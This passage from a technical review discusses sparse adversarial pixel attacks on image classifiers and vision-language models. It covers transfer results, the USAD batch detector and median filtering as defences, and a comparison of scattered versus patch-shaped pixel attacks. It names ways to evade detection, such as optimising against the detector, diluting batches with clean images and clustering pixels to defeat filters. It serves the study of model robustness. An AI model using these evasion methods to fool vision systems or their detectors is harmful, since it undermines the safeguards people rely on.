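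Hu and colleagues tested transfer to six vision-language models that write captions and answer questions. They optimised the X on a CLIP-type model and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The caption score dropped from 70.2 to 11.6 for OpenFlamingo, but only from 75.0 to 59.0 for one version of BLIP-2. In question answering, the largest drop was from 63.0 to 18.6, for another version of BLIP-2. All six models have image encoders from the CLIP family, so the X only had to transfer between closely related encoders, or from an encoder to the language model attached to it.

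Neither study includes a dense attack, so the results don't settle whether sparse or dense changes transfer better.

### Visibility and detection

Twenty pixels with extreme colours are usually easier to see than a dense change of 8/255, and limiting the size of sparse changes doesn't necessarily hide them. GPT-4o rated how natural images looked on a four-point scale, and its average rating fell from 3.65 for the originals to between 2.71 and 2.89 for images with Hu and colleagues' X, which they call imperceptible. The lighting attacks scored lower, at about 1.8 to 2.3. Zhang and colleagues describe their patches as almost invisible, based on example images with amplified changes. Neither team asked people whether they could see the changes.

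Software can also look for attacks that people miss. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, developed a detector that examines a batch of images instead of judging each one separately. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the batch and on a reference set of clean images, and record the features just before the final layer.
2. Compare how widely the features spread in the two sets.
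3. Add random noise to each image several times, and compare how the features of the two sets respond.
4. Combine the two comparisons into one number.
5. Mix the two sets, split them at random many times and compute the same number for each split. Raise an alarm if the original number exceeds 95% of these.

The last step keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5% if clean batches come from the same distribution as the reference set. A harmless change, such as a new camera, could also set off the alarm.

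On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged every batch of ten images that PGD had changed by up to 4/255. The best older method of the same type, which compares the average features of the two sets, flagged 75.2%. When the attacker also tried to keep the detector's score low, detection dropped to 81.8% for ten images but was still 99.8% for twenty. Mixing in clean images worked better for the attacker. With batches of 50 images, 80% of them clean, the detector flagged only 35.0%. Comparing spread alone flagged 77.8%, so combining the two measures isn't always an improvement.

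Zhou and colleagues also tested ℓ0 attacks, but these figures are all for dense PGD and shouldn't be applied to sparse changes. The method could in principle work on sparse attacks, because a sparse attack that fools the network must also alter its features. But the features may spread by quite different amounts and respond quite differently to noise.

Changes to isolated pixels are vulnerable to median filtering in a way that dense changes are not. A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value of the 3×3 block around it. If at most four of the nine values have changed, the result lies within the range of the unchanged ones, so an extreme colour disappears. Twenty random pixels in a 32×32 image rarely have changed neighbours, so the filter would remove nearly all of them. The filter is not a reliable defence, because an attacker who knows about it can cluster the pixels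 or include the filter in the attack. It also blurs clean images, which can lower accuracy.

### Scattered or contiguous pixels

Clustering the changed pixels also changes what the network receives. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) compared attacks on scattered pixels with attacks on rows, columns, diagonals and square patches. Each attack could change 4, 9 or 16 pixels to any colour. They tested four multimodal models, which match images with text, and two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, using 100 correctly classified images per model.

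Their attack extends the evolutionary search of Su and colleagues. It keeps 300 candidate changes and combines them into new ones for 100 generations, so it uses up to 30,000 queries per image.

Scattered pixels worked best in most cases. In targeted attacks on CLIP, for example, changing 4 scattered pixels succeeded on 50% of images and changing 16 succeeded on 68%, while square patches with the same number of pixels succeeded on 33% and 50%. On AltCLIP, the square patch did slightly better at 16 pixels.

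ALIGN was the clear exception. A 4×4 patch, less than 0.02% of the image, caused a misclassification in 99% of cases and produced the attacker's chosen class in 74%. Trying random patches without evolutionary search still caused a misclassification in 85%.

Botocan and colleagues attribute the difference to the image encoder. CLIP, AltCLIP and GroupViT use vision transformers, and scattered pixels reach more of their patches than a compact square does. The CLIP model divides the image into 49 patches. Sixteen random pixels land in about 14 of them, whereas a 4×4 square usually lies inside one. ALIGN uses a convolutional encoder, which scans the image with small filters, so a compact square can fill a whole filter. In targeted attacks on ALIGN, the success rate rose sharply as the square grew from 2×2 to 3×3, the size of those filters, and more slowly after that.

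The explanation is plausible but is based on only one convolutional multimodal model. Both ordinary classifiers are convolutional too, but scattered pixels worked best on them. Botocan and colleagues suggest that one of these, VAN, resists compact changes because its filters have gaps between the pixels they use. The other, ResNet-50, has ordinary filters, so the explanation doesn't fit it.

The search may also work better for some shapes than others. A 4×4 patch is one of the allowed choices of 16 pixels, so the search over scattered pixels must have missed successful changes on ALIGN, as the single-pixel attacks did on ImageNet-100. Sixteen scattered pixels require finding 80 numbers, a position and a colour for each pixel, while a patch requires only 50 because its pixels share one position.

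Overall, the multimodal models were easier to fool than the ordinary classifiers. With 16 pixels, the best targeted attack succeeded on at most 45% of images for ResNet-50 and about 25% for VAN. Botocan and colleagues suspect that training on general image and text pairs, without fixed classes, makes models more vulnerable. But the multimodal models were also less accurate on ImageNet, at 32% to 70% compared with about 80% for the two classifiers. Their correct answers may have had smaller margins, making them easier to overturn with a few pixels.
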